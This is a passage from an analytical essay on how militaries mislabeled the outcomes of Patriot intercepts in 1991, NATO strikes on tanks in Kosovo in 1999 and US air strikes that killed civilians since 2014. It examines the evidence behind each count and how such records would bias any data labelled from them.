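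The first claim that a Patriot had intercepted a Scud came from the Patriot system itself. The system's radar tracks an incoming object, and its computer guides a missile towards it. The missile is supposed to explode within a few metres of the Scud and spray the warhead with metal fragments, so it does not need a direct hit.

The computer then displayed "probable kill" if the Patriot had exploded near the point where the computer expected the target to be. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile System*, the computer would record a probable kill even if the fuse went off at up to six times the distance needed for a likely kill. The target could also be the wrong object, because Iraq's modified Scuds tended to break up as they fell. At least 45 percent of the 158 Patriots fired went after debris or false targets.

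Some of the kills may not have involved a Scud. The Department of Defense's *TAB D Analysis of CURR Scud Incident List* lists five of six Scuds as destroyed by Patriots over Riyadh on 20 January. The department found no verified launch at that time and thought the crews had probably fired at false targets.

### From 100 percent to 9 percent

Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?* recalled that during the war Schwarzkopf put the Patriot's record at 33 out of 33 and President George H. W. Bush claimed 41 out of 42. Officials told Congress soon afterwards that the rate was 96 percent. Later figures came with definitions, and Davis (1992), in *Operation Desert Storm*, reported the Army's February 1992 definition to Congress on behalf of the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) reviewed the remaining evidence that September.

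| Assessment | Success rate | What counted as a success |
|---|---|---|
| Army, February 1992 | About 70% (over 80% in Saudi Arabia, over 50% in Israel) | Patriot destroyed or disabled the warhead, or made it land outside the protected area |
| Army, revised in 1992 | 70% in Saudi Arabia, 40% in Israel | Patriot hit the Scud, without necessarily destroying it |
| Army, revised in 1992 | 52% | Patriot destroyed the Scud |
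| Army, revised in 1992 | 25% | Army had high confidence that Patriot destroyed the warhead |
| GAO, September 1992 | 9% | Strong evidence that Patriot destroyed the warhead |

The Army's figures of 52 and 25 percent both cover the roughly 47 engagements in Saudi Arabia and Israel combined. The 25 percent figure counts only the warheads that the Army was highly confident a Patriot had destroyed.

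"Intercepted" was hard to define because a Patriot could protect the people below by setting off the Scud's warhead in the air, turning it into a dud, or knocking it off course into empty desert. None of these outcomes would necessarily leave clear evidence. *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness* (Hildreth, 1992), a Congressional Research Service analysis, set out the Army's scoring rules. The Army counted a "warhead kill" when the Patriot exploded, burnt or disabled the warhead, and a "mission kill" when it diverted the Scud without significant damage to the defended area. It counted "no kill" only when a large explosion on the ground caused significant damage.

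The scoring had no category for engagements with unknown results. Hildreth suggested adding "probable kill", "probable miss" and "unknown". The Israelis were much stricter than the Army and counted any explosion on the ground as a failure. The Israeli defence analyst Reuven Pedatzur told the House committee that Israeli officers credited the Patriot with hitting only one warhead and perhaps partially damaging two others.

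### Kills inferred from silence

The Army's usual proof of a warhead kill was that nobody had reported damage on the ground, so it was labeling missing data as a kill. That may be reasonable in a dense city, where people would notice an explosion. But Hildreth found that in about a fifth of the kills, the warhead could have come down in open or thinly populated country.

The ground reports were also limited. They came mainly from one engineer, who spent 24 days in Saudi Arabia and reached the sites days or weeks after the impacts, when people had often filled in the craters and removed the debris. His draft covered about a third of the Saudi engagements. Davis found that one of its photographs, supposedly of a warhead disabled by a Patriot, showed a Scud's fuel tank.

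The Army's other main source was a spreadsheet that a training command had filled in from telephone calls. Some entries listed more warheads destroyed by Patriot crews than missiles launched by Iraq. Others listed a destroyed warhead when the notes of the call described a Scud that the Patriot had diverted. The officer in charge was not surprised by these discrepancies, because he had made the spreadsheet to keep colleagues up to date with events, not to measure performance.

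A fairer test would have compared the Scuds that Patriots engaged to the Scuds they did not. The Army had some of the evidence for this comparison. The House Committee on Government Operations found that some Scuds that no Patriot had engaged also broke up in flight and had warheads that were duds or only partly burnt. The Army treated these same signs as important evidence of a kill whenever a Patriot had been in the air.

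The GAO looked for evidence that did not depend on a lack of reported damage. The strongest evidence came from recovered Scuds that had Patriot fragments or fragment holes in them, and from radar data that showed a Scud slowing dramatically amid debris after an interception. About 9 percent of engagements, or roughly four Scuds, had this kind of evidence. Another 16 percent had weaker support, such as computer data showing that a Patriot had come close and a ground report that mentioned no damage. Together these make up the 25 percent in which the Army had high confidence.

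There is strong evidence that the Patriot worked in nine percent of engagements, but this is not an estimate of its success rate, because some warheads may have exploded harmlessly in the air without leaving fragments to find. The GAO concluded that nobody could say precisely how well the system had performed.

### Postol's videotapes

Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, looked for an independent answer in television footage. In *Optical Evidence Indicating Patriot High Miss Rates During the Gulf War* (Postol, 1992), he described tapes of about 15 engagements that showed roughly 25 clear misses and one clear interception, which might have been of a fuel tank. Most of the Patriots appeared to miss by hundreds of metres. A Patriot's warhead throws out about 1,000 fragments, which spread as they travel, so a burst at 30 metres is one-ninth as likely to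 damage the target as a burst at ten.

Postol then tested the Army's claim of an 80 percent interception rate in Saudi Arabia. Crews had fired about three Patriots at each Scud. If *p* is the chance that one Patriot succeeds, the chance that at least one of three does is 1 − (1 − *p*)³. For this to equal 80 percent, *p* must be about 0.42, so around four in ten of the Patriots on film should have succeeded. He calculated that the odds against seeing only one success and 25 misses were more than 60,000 to 1. If the true interception rate had been 40 percent, the odds would still have been about 17 to 1.

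The arithmetic is sound if the tapes are a fair sample and the Patriots that appeared to miss did miss. Peter Zimmerman, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, disputed that the misses were real, using charts and tapes from Raytheon, the Patriot's manufacturer. Television records 30 frames a second, and a Scud falls about 35 metres between frames. A Patriot that exploded at the right moment would therefore appear on film to explode behind its target.

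The GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) reported expert opinion that a single camera cannot measure the distance between two objects in the sky, and that television companies might have spliced different engagements together. The experts also rejected Postol's claim that the tapes showed a fireball of more than 100 metres, because a test photograph showed a burst about ten metres across. The experts included people from the Army and industry, and the GAO did not analyse the tapes itself. But it wrote that both Postol and Pentagon officials generally agreed with its findings.

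The tapes can't provide a success rate, but they are probably still evidence against a rate of 80 percent. A delay of one video frame explains an apparent miss of 35 metres, or 70 by the GAO experts' estimate, but Postol put some of the misses at more than 1,800 metres.

Charles Zraket, a former president of the research company MITRE, preferred to judge the Patriot by the damage on the ground. A Scud carried 500 to 600 pounds of explosive, enough to demolish most houses, and he argued that something must have prevented much worse destruction in Israel and Saudi Arabia. Some Scuds failed on their own, which weakens his argument, though nobody knows how many did.

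### The people who kept the score

Nine officials from the Patriot programme office and related Army offices assessed the Patriot for the Army, together with staff from Raytheon. By April 1992, the Army had paid Raytheon $520,000 for its part in the analysis. The Patriot's reputation affected future budgets, since its apparent success had helped to justify requests for improvements to the system and more money for missile defence generally.

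The House committee did not accuse the crews, and thought that many officials had repeated false figures in good faith. The misleading computer display came first, and each later step relied on the one before. The Army withdrew its February assessment only after congressional investigators began requesting the records. Major General Jay Garner then told the committee that the Patriot had delivered "a miracle performance". He said the Army had no scientific proof of this but had collected the best data it could in a war. Postol agreed that the system had been a great political and psychological success, and said that before the war he might have thought a 10 percent success rate pretty good.

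Crews could set the Patriot to an automatic mode, in which the computer launched missiles by itself. The system then both chose the targets and supplied the first label for each result, and the office responsible for the Patriot decided which labels to keep. Anyone using the wartime scores to improve the software would have found almost nothing to correct, because nearly every engagement was scored as a success. The engineers evidently had better information, since according to Davis they changed the software twice after the first engagements, to make the Patriots intercept Scuds higher up and to reduce the number of false targets.

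## Tank strikes in Kosovo, 1999

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in the spring of 1999 to stop Serb forces from killing and expelling Albanians in Kosovo. It kept its ground troops out of the fighting, so the Yugoslav army could scatter its tanks under trees and in villages without worrying about a ground attack. *Disjointed War* (Nardulli, Perry et al., 2002), a RAND study for the US Army, reports that clouds covered at least half the sky 72 percent of the time. NATO's pilots generally stayed at medium altitude, out of reach of the lighter air defences, and had to identify vehicles from there.

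In the Gulf War, staff tracked bomb damage on paper. By 1999 most of the information was in networked databases, according to *True Blue* (Air Force Magazine, 2000) by Rebecca Grant, who had been a consultant on the Air Force's analysis of the war. NATO could therefore review 1,955 pilot reports about mobile targets one at a time, whereas most of the Gulf estimates had been totals.

### From 120 tanks to 93

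Wartime claims were already high by mid-May. A Pentagon spokesman said then that NATO had taken out a third of the Serbs' tanks, armoured personnel carriers and artillery pieces, according to DVIDS's *NATO, U.S. Claim Milosevic Uses Refugees as Human Shields*. General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander, later estimated that there had been 1,550 of these in Kosovo, so a third would be more than 500. NATO's review confirmed hits on only 66 by 30 April, and about 18 a day in the second half of May, when the pace had picked up. Even at that faster rate from 1 May, the total by mid-May would have been below 340.

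On 10 June, as the war ended, the Pentagon announced that NATO had hit about 120 tanks. Other counts followed:

| Date | Who counted | Number | What the number covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the war | Pilots | 181 | Claimed hits on tanks and self-propelled guns |
| Undated | US Air Forces in Europe | 124 | Pilots' claims it thought plausible |
| Undated | NATO's Joint Analysis Center | 110 | Its own estimate from the same claims |
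| 10 June 1999 | Pentagon | About 120 | Tanks and self-propelled guns, presented as kills |
| 16 June 1999 | Yugoslav army commander | 13 | Tanks lost |
| July 1999 | NATO's ground team | 26 | Wrecks of 14 tanks and 12 self-propelled guns |
| 16 September 1999 | NATO | 93 | Tanks and self-propelled guns "successfully struck" |

A self-propelled gun is an artillery piece on its own tracked vehicle. It looks much like a tank from the air, and pilots reported it as one. Most of the public argument ignored this. In May 2000 Newsweek published the ground team's findings, and The Irish Times' *Report claims NATO lost war in Kosovo* repeated the magazine's comparison of "14 tanks, not 120". Only the 120 included self-propelled guns. With these guns included in both figures, searchers found wrecks for 26 of the 120, or 22 percent instead of 12.

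Officials also used "struck" and related terms inconsistently. When Defense Secretary William Cohen presented the June figures, he spoke of "destroying" more than a third of the armoured vehicles, but the accompanying chart had no note on whether its numbers meant vehicles destroyed, damaged or merely attacked. By September, NATO was using the term "successful strike", which, as Nardulli and colleagues explain, implied that an aircraft had delivered its weapon on what appeared to be a valid target. A British minister told Parliament that "successfully struck" meant destroyed or damaged (Hansard, 2000). Phil Haun, an A-10 pilot who stood beside Clark at the September press conference, wrote 20 years later that NATO's 93 consisted of 26 catastrophic losses and 67 severely damaged tanks. Someone compiling a database could therefore label the same 67 vehicles "attacked", "damaged" or "severely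 damaged", with some official support for each label.

### Searching Kosovo on foot

Clark sent the Munitions Effectiveness Assessment Team to Kosovo after the Yugoslav army withdrew. The team had 30 to 35 members, mostly Americans, with experience in operations, intelligence, targeting and bomb disposal. Some of them first went to an air base in Germany, where pilots such as Haun described the vehicles they had attacked. In July the team visited 429 places named in the mission reports, travelling by helicopter and on foot. They interviewed witnesses, searched the craters for debris and looked for marks that a heavy transporter or a towed tank would have left.

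The team's purpose is disputed. In Air Force Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* (2000), its deputy leader, Lieutenant Colonel Michael Duvall, said its job was to study the weapons, for instance whether a fuze had worked properly, and "not to account for successful strikes". John Barry, who co-wrote the Newsweek story, replied in Air Force Magazine's *Letters* (2000) that Clark had sent the team to check Yugoslav claims of minimal damage. Either way, the team could count only what was still at the strike sites, the newest of which were four weeks old and the oldest about three months.

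All 26 wrecked tanks and self-propelled guns were beyond repair. At many sites where pilots had reported killing a tank or an armoured carrier, the team found wrecks of other military vehicles or civilian ones. It concluded that pilots had probably misidentified some of these vehicles, as they had in Normandy and Iraq. A tank claim with no matching tank wreck could therefore be a real hit on another vehicle, such as a lorry.

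The wreck count also has problems. Newsweek reported 18 destroyed armoured carriers, but the British minister gave 12. A wreck does not show who destroyed it or when. Haun, in a military journal article, mentions derelict hulks that pilots had bombed several times.

### Confirming the other 67

Brigadier General John Corley of the US Air Force led the review that produced the September figures. About 200 people worked on it around the clock for nine weeks. They started with each pilot's report and looked for at least one other source to support it, such as cockpit video, satellite or drone images, a forward air controller's account or a human informant. The controllers were often pilots themselves, who found targets and directed other aircraft to them. The Independent's *Doubts still linger over Nato's war evidence* gives the results for the 181 tank claims:

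| Result of the review | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wreck found on the ground | 26 | 14% |
| Confirmed by other sources | 67 | 37% |
| Impossible to confirm | 60 | 33% |
| Duplicate report of another hit | 19 | 10% |
| Decoy | 9 | 5% |

These records are better than any from Mortain, where searchers could rarely connect a particular claim to a particular tank. Their quality depends on the 67. Across all types of target, 55 percent of the confirmed strikes had only one source besides the pilot. Corley had told reporters that three or more sources were available more than 85 percent of the time, but he later explained that this figure applied only to the other 45 percent of confirmed strikes.

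Barry's most damaging claim was that in just over four in ten of the single-source cases, the only support was a bomb flash that an American satellite had detected in infrared. That would be more than a fifth of all the confirmed strikes. Stephen Aubin, who had written the magazine's criticism of Newsweek, replied without discussing the flashes. He said Corley's team regarded the single-source cases as its "definitive" category, in which the second source was strong enough to remove all doubt.

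A flash is poor evidence of a hit because a bomb that misses also explodes. Suppose pilots claim 100 hits, of which 50 are real, and the satellite detects nine out of ten explosions. It will "confirm" 45 real hits and 45 false ones, so the confirmed claims are no more accurate than the original list. A second source helps only if it would probably look different when the claim is false. Even video may fail this test if it stops before impact. Haun (2019), who fired Maverick guided missiles in Kosovo, notes in *Attacking Fielded Forces* that the picture from a Maverick ended when the missile left the aircraft.

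Haun also describes drawing a wrong conclusion from several pieces of correct evidence. On 12 May he was searching a village where intelligence had reported tanks, and saw a long metal barn. Heavy vehicles had left muddy tracks between the barn and freshly dug earth banks of the kind that Yugoslav tanks used for protection. After getting permission to attack, he set the barn on fire. The smoke was the same yellowish green that other pilots had reported the day before, after attacking a building full of military vehicles. He believed for more than a decade that he had destroyed armour. In 2010 he visited the farm, and the family told him that the tanks had left the day before the attack and that the barn had held their tractor, their car and 60 sheep.

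He visited six strike sites on that trip. Where he had seen the target, witnesses confirmed his reports, including that of a self-propelled gun he had hit with a Maverick on 8 April. The barn was the only site where he had inferred the target from other signs. Six sites near main roads are far too few to estimate an error rate, but if the distinction holds more widely, a field recording whether the target was seen or inferred would be one of the most useful in a strike database.

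### Were there 16 extra tanks?

Two pilots who report a burning tank in the same valley may have hit the same tank. According to Grant, reviewers logged a claimed hit as a multiple strike if it was within two nautical miles of another vehicle strike. A circle of that radius covers about 43 square kilometres. The rule guards against the kind of double counting that happened near Falaise, but it could also merge separate losses, since a column of tanks would easily fit inside the circle.

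Barry accused the reviewers of bending the rule. He wrote that Air Force documents showed they could build a case for only 77 tank kills, and that "in a final flurry" they had reclassified 16 strikes from multiple hits to separate kills. The two figures add up to 93.

Aubin denied this. He said the 77 were in addition to the 26 wrecks, and that reviewers had then removed ten tanks they had counted twice, which gives 26 + 77 − 10 = 93. NATO's published split of 26 wrecks and 67 other confirmed strikes is consistent with both accounts, because 77 minus 10 is 67 and, if the 77 included the wrecks, as in Barry's version, the 51 others plus 16 also make 67. Only the individual strike records would show who was right, and readers need a security clearance to see the reports based on them.

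The two men also gave incompatible figures for the weapons. Barry wrote that NATO used 956 munitions against the tanks, of which 40 were guided. Aubin wrote that the Air Force credited guided weapons with 81.7 percent of tank kills, or 76 of the 93. Forty weapons cannot account for 76 kills unless the figures cover different sets of strikes. As with the rockets in Normandy, anyone comparing weapons with these records would get opposite answers depending on whose figures they used.

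### Where were the missing tanks?

According to The Independent's *Nato hits were only a tenth of those claimed, says US air force*, Newsweek concluded that investigators had found evidence for only 58 of 744 "confirmed" strikes on all kinds of target, or 8 percent. The magazine counted a strike as a miss when investigators found no wreck. NATO argued that the Yugoslavs had removed the damaged vehicles, which armies normally do.

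There is some evidence that damaged vehicles had been taken away. Corley showed reporters video of Yugoslav transporters hauling armoured carriers and other equipment under tarpaulins. Grant says the army used about a hundred heavy transporters to take tanks away. At the site of Haun's strike on 8 April, villagers said that Serb forces or NATO's own peacekeepers had towed away several damaged vehicles. Haun found that of everything he had attacked during the war, the Yugoslavs had left behind only what he hit in the final days.

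The ground team reported no drag marks, however, and Barry stressed that it had found no debris in the craters. A crew towing away a tank would probably leave some fragments behind. Corley had told reporters that tow marks were "clearly evident" in several places, which Barry called a misrepresentation of the team's report. Nardulli and colleagues thought the Yugoslavs had removed few wrecks, because they had few heavy transporters, were under constant threat from the air and had little reason to take risks for scrap.

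The fighting near Mount Pastrik is a fairer test of whether removal was the main explanation for the missing wrecks, because it took place around the end of May. Albanian guerrillas attacked there, which forced Yugoslav units into the open, and B-52 bombers struck the area. A pilot at the September press conference said that "quite a few vehicles" had been destroyed. The ground team searched the area extensively and found no destroyed vehicles or fragments of them, though this should have been one of the hardest places to remove wreckage.

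The losses implied by Yugoslavia's arms-control declarations are too low to use even as a minimum, so they do not strengthen the sceptics' case. Under a 1996 agreement, Yugoslavia declared 1,025 tanks at the start of 1999 and 1,016 a year later, nine fewer. Its declared total for the one type of self-propelled gun on the list fell from 83 to 82. But NATO's team had found 14 wrecked tanks and 12 wrecked self-propelled guns. Yugoslavia may have replaced some losses, left some vehicles off its lists or given false numbers.

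The Yugoslav commander claimed to have lost 13 tanks, only one fewer than the 14 tank wrecks. He also claimed to have shot down 47 NATO aircraft, but enemy fire had brought down two, according to *NATO's Air War for Kosovo* (Lambeth, 2001).

### Putting limits on the number

A reference standard can be much better at confirming one answer than the other. A burnt-out tank at the place a pilot named is strong evidence of a kill, but an empty field is only weak evidence of a miss, because the pilot may have hit a decoy, the tank may have been hit and then driven off, or somebody may have removed the wreck. In such cases the records can provide only a lower and an upper limit on the true figure, which researchers call bracketing.

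For tanks and self-propelled guns in Kosovo, the limits depend on what one assumes about the unproven claims:

| Assumption | Vehicles struck | Share of 181 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Only the vehicles with wrecks | 26 | 14% |
| NATO's count, without strikes supported only by a satellite flash | About 72 | 40% |
| NATO's count, if Barry is right about the 16 strikes | 77 | 43% |
| NATO's published count | 93 | 51% |
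| Also every claim that reviewers could not confirm | 153 | 85% |

The second row assumes that flashes were as common among the tank claims as among all confirmed strikes. The last row leaves out only the 19 duplicates and nine decoys, which reviewers had positively ruled out. Aubin's article described the 60 unconfirmed tanks as "probably" struck, which is close to the last row's assumption. The Army reasoned the same way about the Patriot, counting a lack of evidence in the weapon's favour.

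Between 15 and 86 percent of the pilots' claims were therefore wrong. This is a wide range for the most thorough review of air strikes up to then. Even the lower limit on tanks destroyed isn't quite certain, because some of the 26 wrecks may have been derelict before the pilots attacked them.

The range for vehicles destroyed is narrower. If the team found the wrecks of a share *s* of the destroyed vehicles, the number destroyed was 26 / *s*. That gives 26 if the team found every wreck and 52 if it missed half, about the share that searchers missed at the mouth of the Falaise pocket. For all 93 to have been destroyed, the team would have had to miss 72 percent of the wrecks, even though it tried to visit every site in the mission reports.

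Most of the independent evidence suggests that the number of tanks destroyed was near the bottom of the range. Nardulli and colleagues noted that the departing Yugoslav units had high morale and large amounts of undamaged equipment. Their study was for the Army, which has its own interest in the limits of air power. Lambeth's verdict carries more weight because he was writing for the Air Force, at the request of the office Corley directed, and he called NATO's efforts against mobile troops in Kosovo "almost completely ineffective". Neither study shows how many of the 67 were damaged. A tank that lost a track could have been repaired on the spot and driven home, so NATO may have struck several dozen vehicles that it did not destroy.

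A developer turning these records into damage labels would have 26 claims with good evidence of a kill, 28 that reviewers had ruled out as duplicates or decoys, and 127 (70 percent) that should be labeled "unknown". Following NATO's list instead of the wreck count would change 67 labels from "unknown" to "struck". Using only the claims with wrecks would avoid that choice but leave an unrepresentative sample. Nearly all the destroyed equipment was on or near roads, all 26 wrecks were beyond repair, and vehicles hit in the last days of the war were the most likely to have been left behind. A program trained on those 26 would learn very little about tanks hit away from roads or tanks with repairable damage, such as a broken track.

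## Civilian deaths in American air strikes since 2014

Air forces overcounted the tanks they destroyed in Normandy, Iraq and Kosovo. In the American air wars since 2014, by contrast, the best-documented errors are outcome labels that leave out civilians the strikes killed.

In August 2014, the United States and its allies began bombing the Islamic State (ISIS), an armed group that had seized large parts of Iraq and Syria. Over the next five years, American forces carried out more than 50,000 air strikes in those two countries and Afghanistan, according to *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021), a New York Times investigation. President Barack Obama called it the most precise air campaign in history. The military counted 1,417 civilian deaths in the campaign against ISIS.

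### How a report became "credible"

In practice, a strike's recorded civilian death toll was zero until somebody reported otherwise. Sometimes the crew or an analyst did, for example after noticing a civilian car in the video just before the bomb landed. More often the report came from outside, through a news outlet, social media or a monitoring group such as Airwars. An assessment officer then checked whether the report gave a specific place and a time to within 48 hours, and whether the coalition's logs showed a matching strike. Only reports that passed these checks led to a video review. The officer classed a report as credible if it was "more likely than not" that the strike had killed or injured civilians, and otherwise as noncredible.

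Azmat Khan, the journalist who led the investigation, used freedom of information requests and lawsuits to get 1,311 of at least 2,866 assessments from September 2014 to January 2018. Officers found 216 of the reports credible, about one in six. They rejected about a quarter of the others for lack of detail, and more than half because they found either no matching strike in the logs or too many. So in roughly three-quarters of the rejections, the officer reached no view on whether civilians had died.

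The logs were a weak basis for rejecting a report. An Air Force captain who assessed these reports told two reporters, "We have 100 percent accountability of where all of our weapons are employed." But when the reporters asked about a damaged water plant in the Iraqi town of Qaiyara, analysts said the nearest logged strike was 600 metres away, although the coalition had published a video of a direct hit on the plant. A spokesman explained a similar mismatch at the town's main bridge by saying that crews had attacked several targets within an hour and the log listed only one.

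Cultural misunderstandings also led officers to reject true reports. In January 2017, people wrote online that a strike had hit a funeral in western Mosul. An officer searched the logs for strikes near the closest cemetery, found none and closed the case. The mourners had gathered at the dead man's house, as is usual in Iraq, and Khan found that eleven of them had died.

When officers did review a strike, they relied mainly on aerial video. In the 1,311 cases, investigators visited one site and interviewed survivors or witnesses in two cases. On 6 January 2017, a strike in the Zerai district of Mosul killed 16 civilians. The officer assessing it relied on 1 minute and 22 seconds of footage that showed no civilian casualties, and so classed the report as noncredible. Rescuers often waited before approaching a bombed house because they feared a second strike, so a short clip would probably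 look the same whether or not a family lay under the rubble. The Pentagon acknowledged the deaths in September 2020, after years of questions from the Times.

### 103 strike sites in northern Iraq

Counting the deaths that the system had missed required visiting strikes that nobody had complained about. Khan and Gopal (2017), in *The Uncounted*, did this in three areas that Iraqi forces had recently retaken from ISIS: the small town of Shura, the centre of Qaiyara, and Aden, a crowded neighbourhood in eastern Mosul. They went to all 103 sites that aircraft had hit while ISIS was in control, and left out damage from ground fighting.

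At each strike site, investigators interviewed witnesses and searched the rubble for bomb fragments, weapons and other signs of ISIS. They compared satellite images from before and after the strike, and checked each death with local officials. They also mapped the houses where ISIS members had lived, to see whether there had been a legitimate target nearby.

The Iraqi air force had bombed the same areas, so Khan and Gopal gave the coordinates to American analysts at the air operations centre in Qatar. The analysts classed a site as a probable coalition strike if it was within 50 metres of a strike in their log. Since the log had gaps, Khan and Gopal also tried a limit of 600 metres.

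| Strikes counted | Number | Killed civilians | Share | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 50 metres of a logged strike | 30 | 6 | 20% | At least 21 |
| Within 600 metres of a logged strike | 65 | 15 | 23% | At least 54 |
| Coalition's own figures for all of Iraq | More than 14,000 | 89 | 0.6% | 466 |

Khan and Gopal concluded that one strike in five had killed a civilian, 31 times the official rate of one in 157.

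The figure of 31 is uncertain. With only 30 strikes in the sample, a rate of 20 percent is consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 10 to 37 percent. All three areas were built up, while the coalition's 14,000 strikes included attacks in open country, where there were fewer people. On the other hand, the sample left out western Mosul, which may have had the most civilian deaths of the war, and everything after December 2016, when more commanders gained the power to call in strikes.

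The coalition's records look poor even if Khan and Gopal's rate is far too high for Iraq as a whole. The next table gives the false-negative label rate for 14,000 strikes, assuming that all 89 acknowledged cases were real. The rate here is the share of strikes with civilian deaths that the coalition recorded as having none.

| Assumed share of strikes that killed civilians | Deadly strikes | False-negative label rate |
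|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,800 | 97% |
| 10% | 1,400 | 94% |
| 5% | 700 | 87% |
| 1% | 140 | 36% |

The coalition would have recorded most of the deadly strikes only if fewer than about 1.3 percent of all its strikes had killed anyone.

In the centre of Qaiyara, 13 of 40 strikes killed 43 civilians, 16 of them children. The coalition had acknowledged one death in or near the town, and the Iraqi air force none. Because these figures cover one area and both forces, the comparison avoids differences between places and the question of whose aircraft dropped the bombs.

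### What the files left out

Khan's later study tested the cases in which the military had admitted harm. Between late 2016 and June 2021, her team visited the sites of 60 credible cases and about three dozen others. In 35 of the credible cases, they could locate the exact point of impact and find survivors. The team then compared what it found with the whole set of files:

| | Pentagon's files | Sites the Times visited |
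|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the military mistook civilians for fighters | 4% | 17% |
| Cases in which it failed to notice civilians | About 20% | 37% |
| Cases with children among the dead or injured | 27% | 62% |

The two columns cover different sets of cases, so some of the gap may come from the choice of sites. But misidentification is the error an air force is least able to find from its own evidence, because the video looks the same on review as it did when analysts made the mistake. In a 2018 study for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Lawrence Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser, and a colleague predicted "systematic undercounting of misidentifications" when few troops were on the ground. Crootof (2026) reports in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that a study of more than 2,000 incidents in Afghanistan attributed half of all civilian harm there to misidentification.

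Even the credible cases were often incomplete. About 37 percent of them had started with a ground investigation by journalists or a non-governmental organisation, and in those cases the military's death tolls roughly matched the investigators' figures. In the rest, Khan found nearly twice as many dead as the military had acknowledged. The accuracy of an outcome label therefore depended on whether outsiders had already investigated the site. The error is systematic because reporters can reach some towns far more easily than others. A program trained on these files to predict civilian harm could learn to predict too little harm in places that investigators rarely reach.

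### Men presumed to be fighters

Civilians killed by mistake could also be counted as dead fighters. On the night of 20 September 2015, coalition aircraft bombed two neighbouring houses in Mosul that belonged to Basim Razzo, an account manager, and his brother. The bombs killed Razzo's wife, daughter, brother and nephew. The coalition counted the four dead as ISIS and posted a video that described the houses as a car-bomb factory.

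Khan and Gopal later obtained part of the internal investigation, which described the houses as an ISIS command centre. They thought an informant had probably confused the houses with an old military compound next door. A drone had filmed the property for 95 minutes over three days. The investigators conceded that the footage showed "no overtly nefarious activity", but they explained the lack of weapons by noting that ISIS fighters did not carry them openly, and they thought men opening a gate for visitors fitted a headquarters. The footage also showed no women or children outdoors, but women rarely went out in Mosul under ISIS, and most of the filming took place in fierce afternoon heat.

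No one could have told a family home from a headquarters by these observations. Khan and Gopal described the Razzos as "guilty until proved innocent". The observations have the same weakness as the infrared flashes in Kosovo, which appeared whether or not a bomb had hit a tank.

The same presumption appears in other cases, and mostly affects men. At Zerai, the crew saw people helping a wounded man out of the ruins and judged him to be an ISIS fighter. Elsewhere, analysts mistook rescuers hurrying towards a bombed building for fighters, and treated men riding motorcycles "in formation" as a sign of an imminent attack. Airwars found that the reason for one strike on 11 May 2017 was a vehicle's speed. In Raqqa in December 2016, the coalition watched a building for six hours and wrongly concluded that the people there had weapons and tactical vests. The strike killed at least seven civilians.

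The largest such error Khan found was at Tokhar, a Syrian hamlet, in July 2016. American special forces reported killing 85 ISIS fighters at three "staging areas". Villagers told Khan that the buildings were houses where about 200 people were sheltering from the fighting, and she documented more than 120 civilian deaths. After an investigation, the military accepted that between seven and 24 civilians "intermixed with the fighters" might have died. If Khan is right, almost all the people the strike team recorded as fighters were farmers or their relatives.

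These labels could do particular damage in training data. Some computer-vision software tags people in drone video as "military-aged males" from their size and the way they walk, as in the fictional strike that Airwars constructed. The tag means only that someone looks like an adult man. But if analysts have recorded most of the men killed in strikes as enemies, a program trained on those records would learn that looking like an adult man is good evidence of being a fighter. It would have few counterexamples, because the dead cannot correct their records. Even Razzo, who survived, wrote to officials and had relatives at American universities, waited 15 months for the coalition to confirm that it had bombed his house. The coalition had judged the report of the strike credible within six weeks, but left it out of the public count because of what a spokesman called "an administrative oversight".

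### The military's case

The coalition's commanders had reasons to distrust outside reports. Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, who had led the coalition, argued in 2017 that the coalition's critics often relied on "scant information phoned in or posted by questionable sources". Airwars works mostly from a distance, using local news, social media and reports by other organisations, while the coalition had strike videos and intelligence that Airwars could not see. In October 2017, Airwars estimated that coalition strikes had killed up to 3,000 civilians in Iraq, six times the official figure.

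Captain Bill Urban, a spokesman for Central Command, told Khan that investigators might be unable to reach a site in hostile territory, and that ISIS based itself among civilians and used them as human shields. "More likely than not" is also a reasonable standard of proof, lower than a criminal court's. The problem was the handling of cases that fell short of it. Reports with too little evidence to judge needed a third category, "unknown", which the Patriot's scoring had also lacked.

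On-site interviews have limits too. Khan and Gopal often arrived months after a strike, and witnesses could rarely tell an American aircraft from an Iraqi one. Families had strong reasons to deny any link to ISIS, since suspicion alone could bring reprisals, so some of the dead they described as civilians may have been members. An American consular officer in Baghdad told Razzo that people came in every day with false stories, but that his was believable. Money was a weak motive for lying, however, because when Khan and Gopal were reporting, nobody in Iraq or Syria had received a condolence payment for a death in this war. Interviews can also miss deaths, for instance if a whole family died or the neighbours fled.

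Lieutenant General Jeffrey Harrigian, who commanded the air operations centre, told the two reporters that the truth required "a combination of both" views, from the air and from the ground. Limited evidence from cases with both views supports him. The Pentagon's latest annual casualty report accepts that three American strikes in Yemen in 2025 killed 5, 80 and 68 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). Airwars' own counts for two of these strikes were close to the Pentagon's: three or four deaths compared with 5, and at least 84 compared with 80.

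The Pentagon did not accept most of the other incidents. Airwars had recorded at least 224 deaths in at least 30 incidents during that campaign. The three accepted incidents account for 153 deaths, about two-thirds of Airwars' total, and a tenth of its incidents. The official record therefore looks fairly complete by death toll, but a developer using it to label each strike would mark about nine in ten of the deadly strikes as harmless. Airwars itself had referred all three accepted cases to the military. It also called the annual report a positive example, because hardly any other armed force publishes one.

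### Kabul, 29 August 2021

During the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, the military watched a man in Kabul load containers into a car, mistook them for explosives, and fired on the car from a drone. The containers held water, according to Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored*. The man was an aid worker, and the strike killed him and nine of his relatives, seven of them children.

American officials announced that the strike had destroyed a vehicle carrying bombs. The damage label, "destroyed", was right, but the identity label, "car bomb", was wrong, and so was any outcome label that left out the ten people killed.

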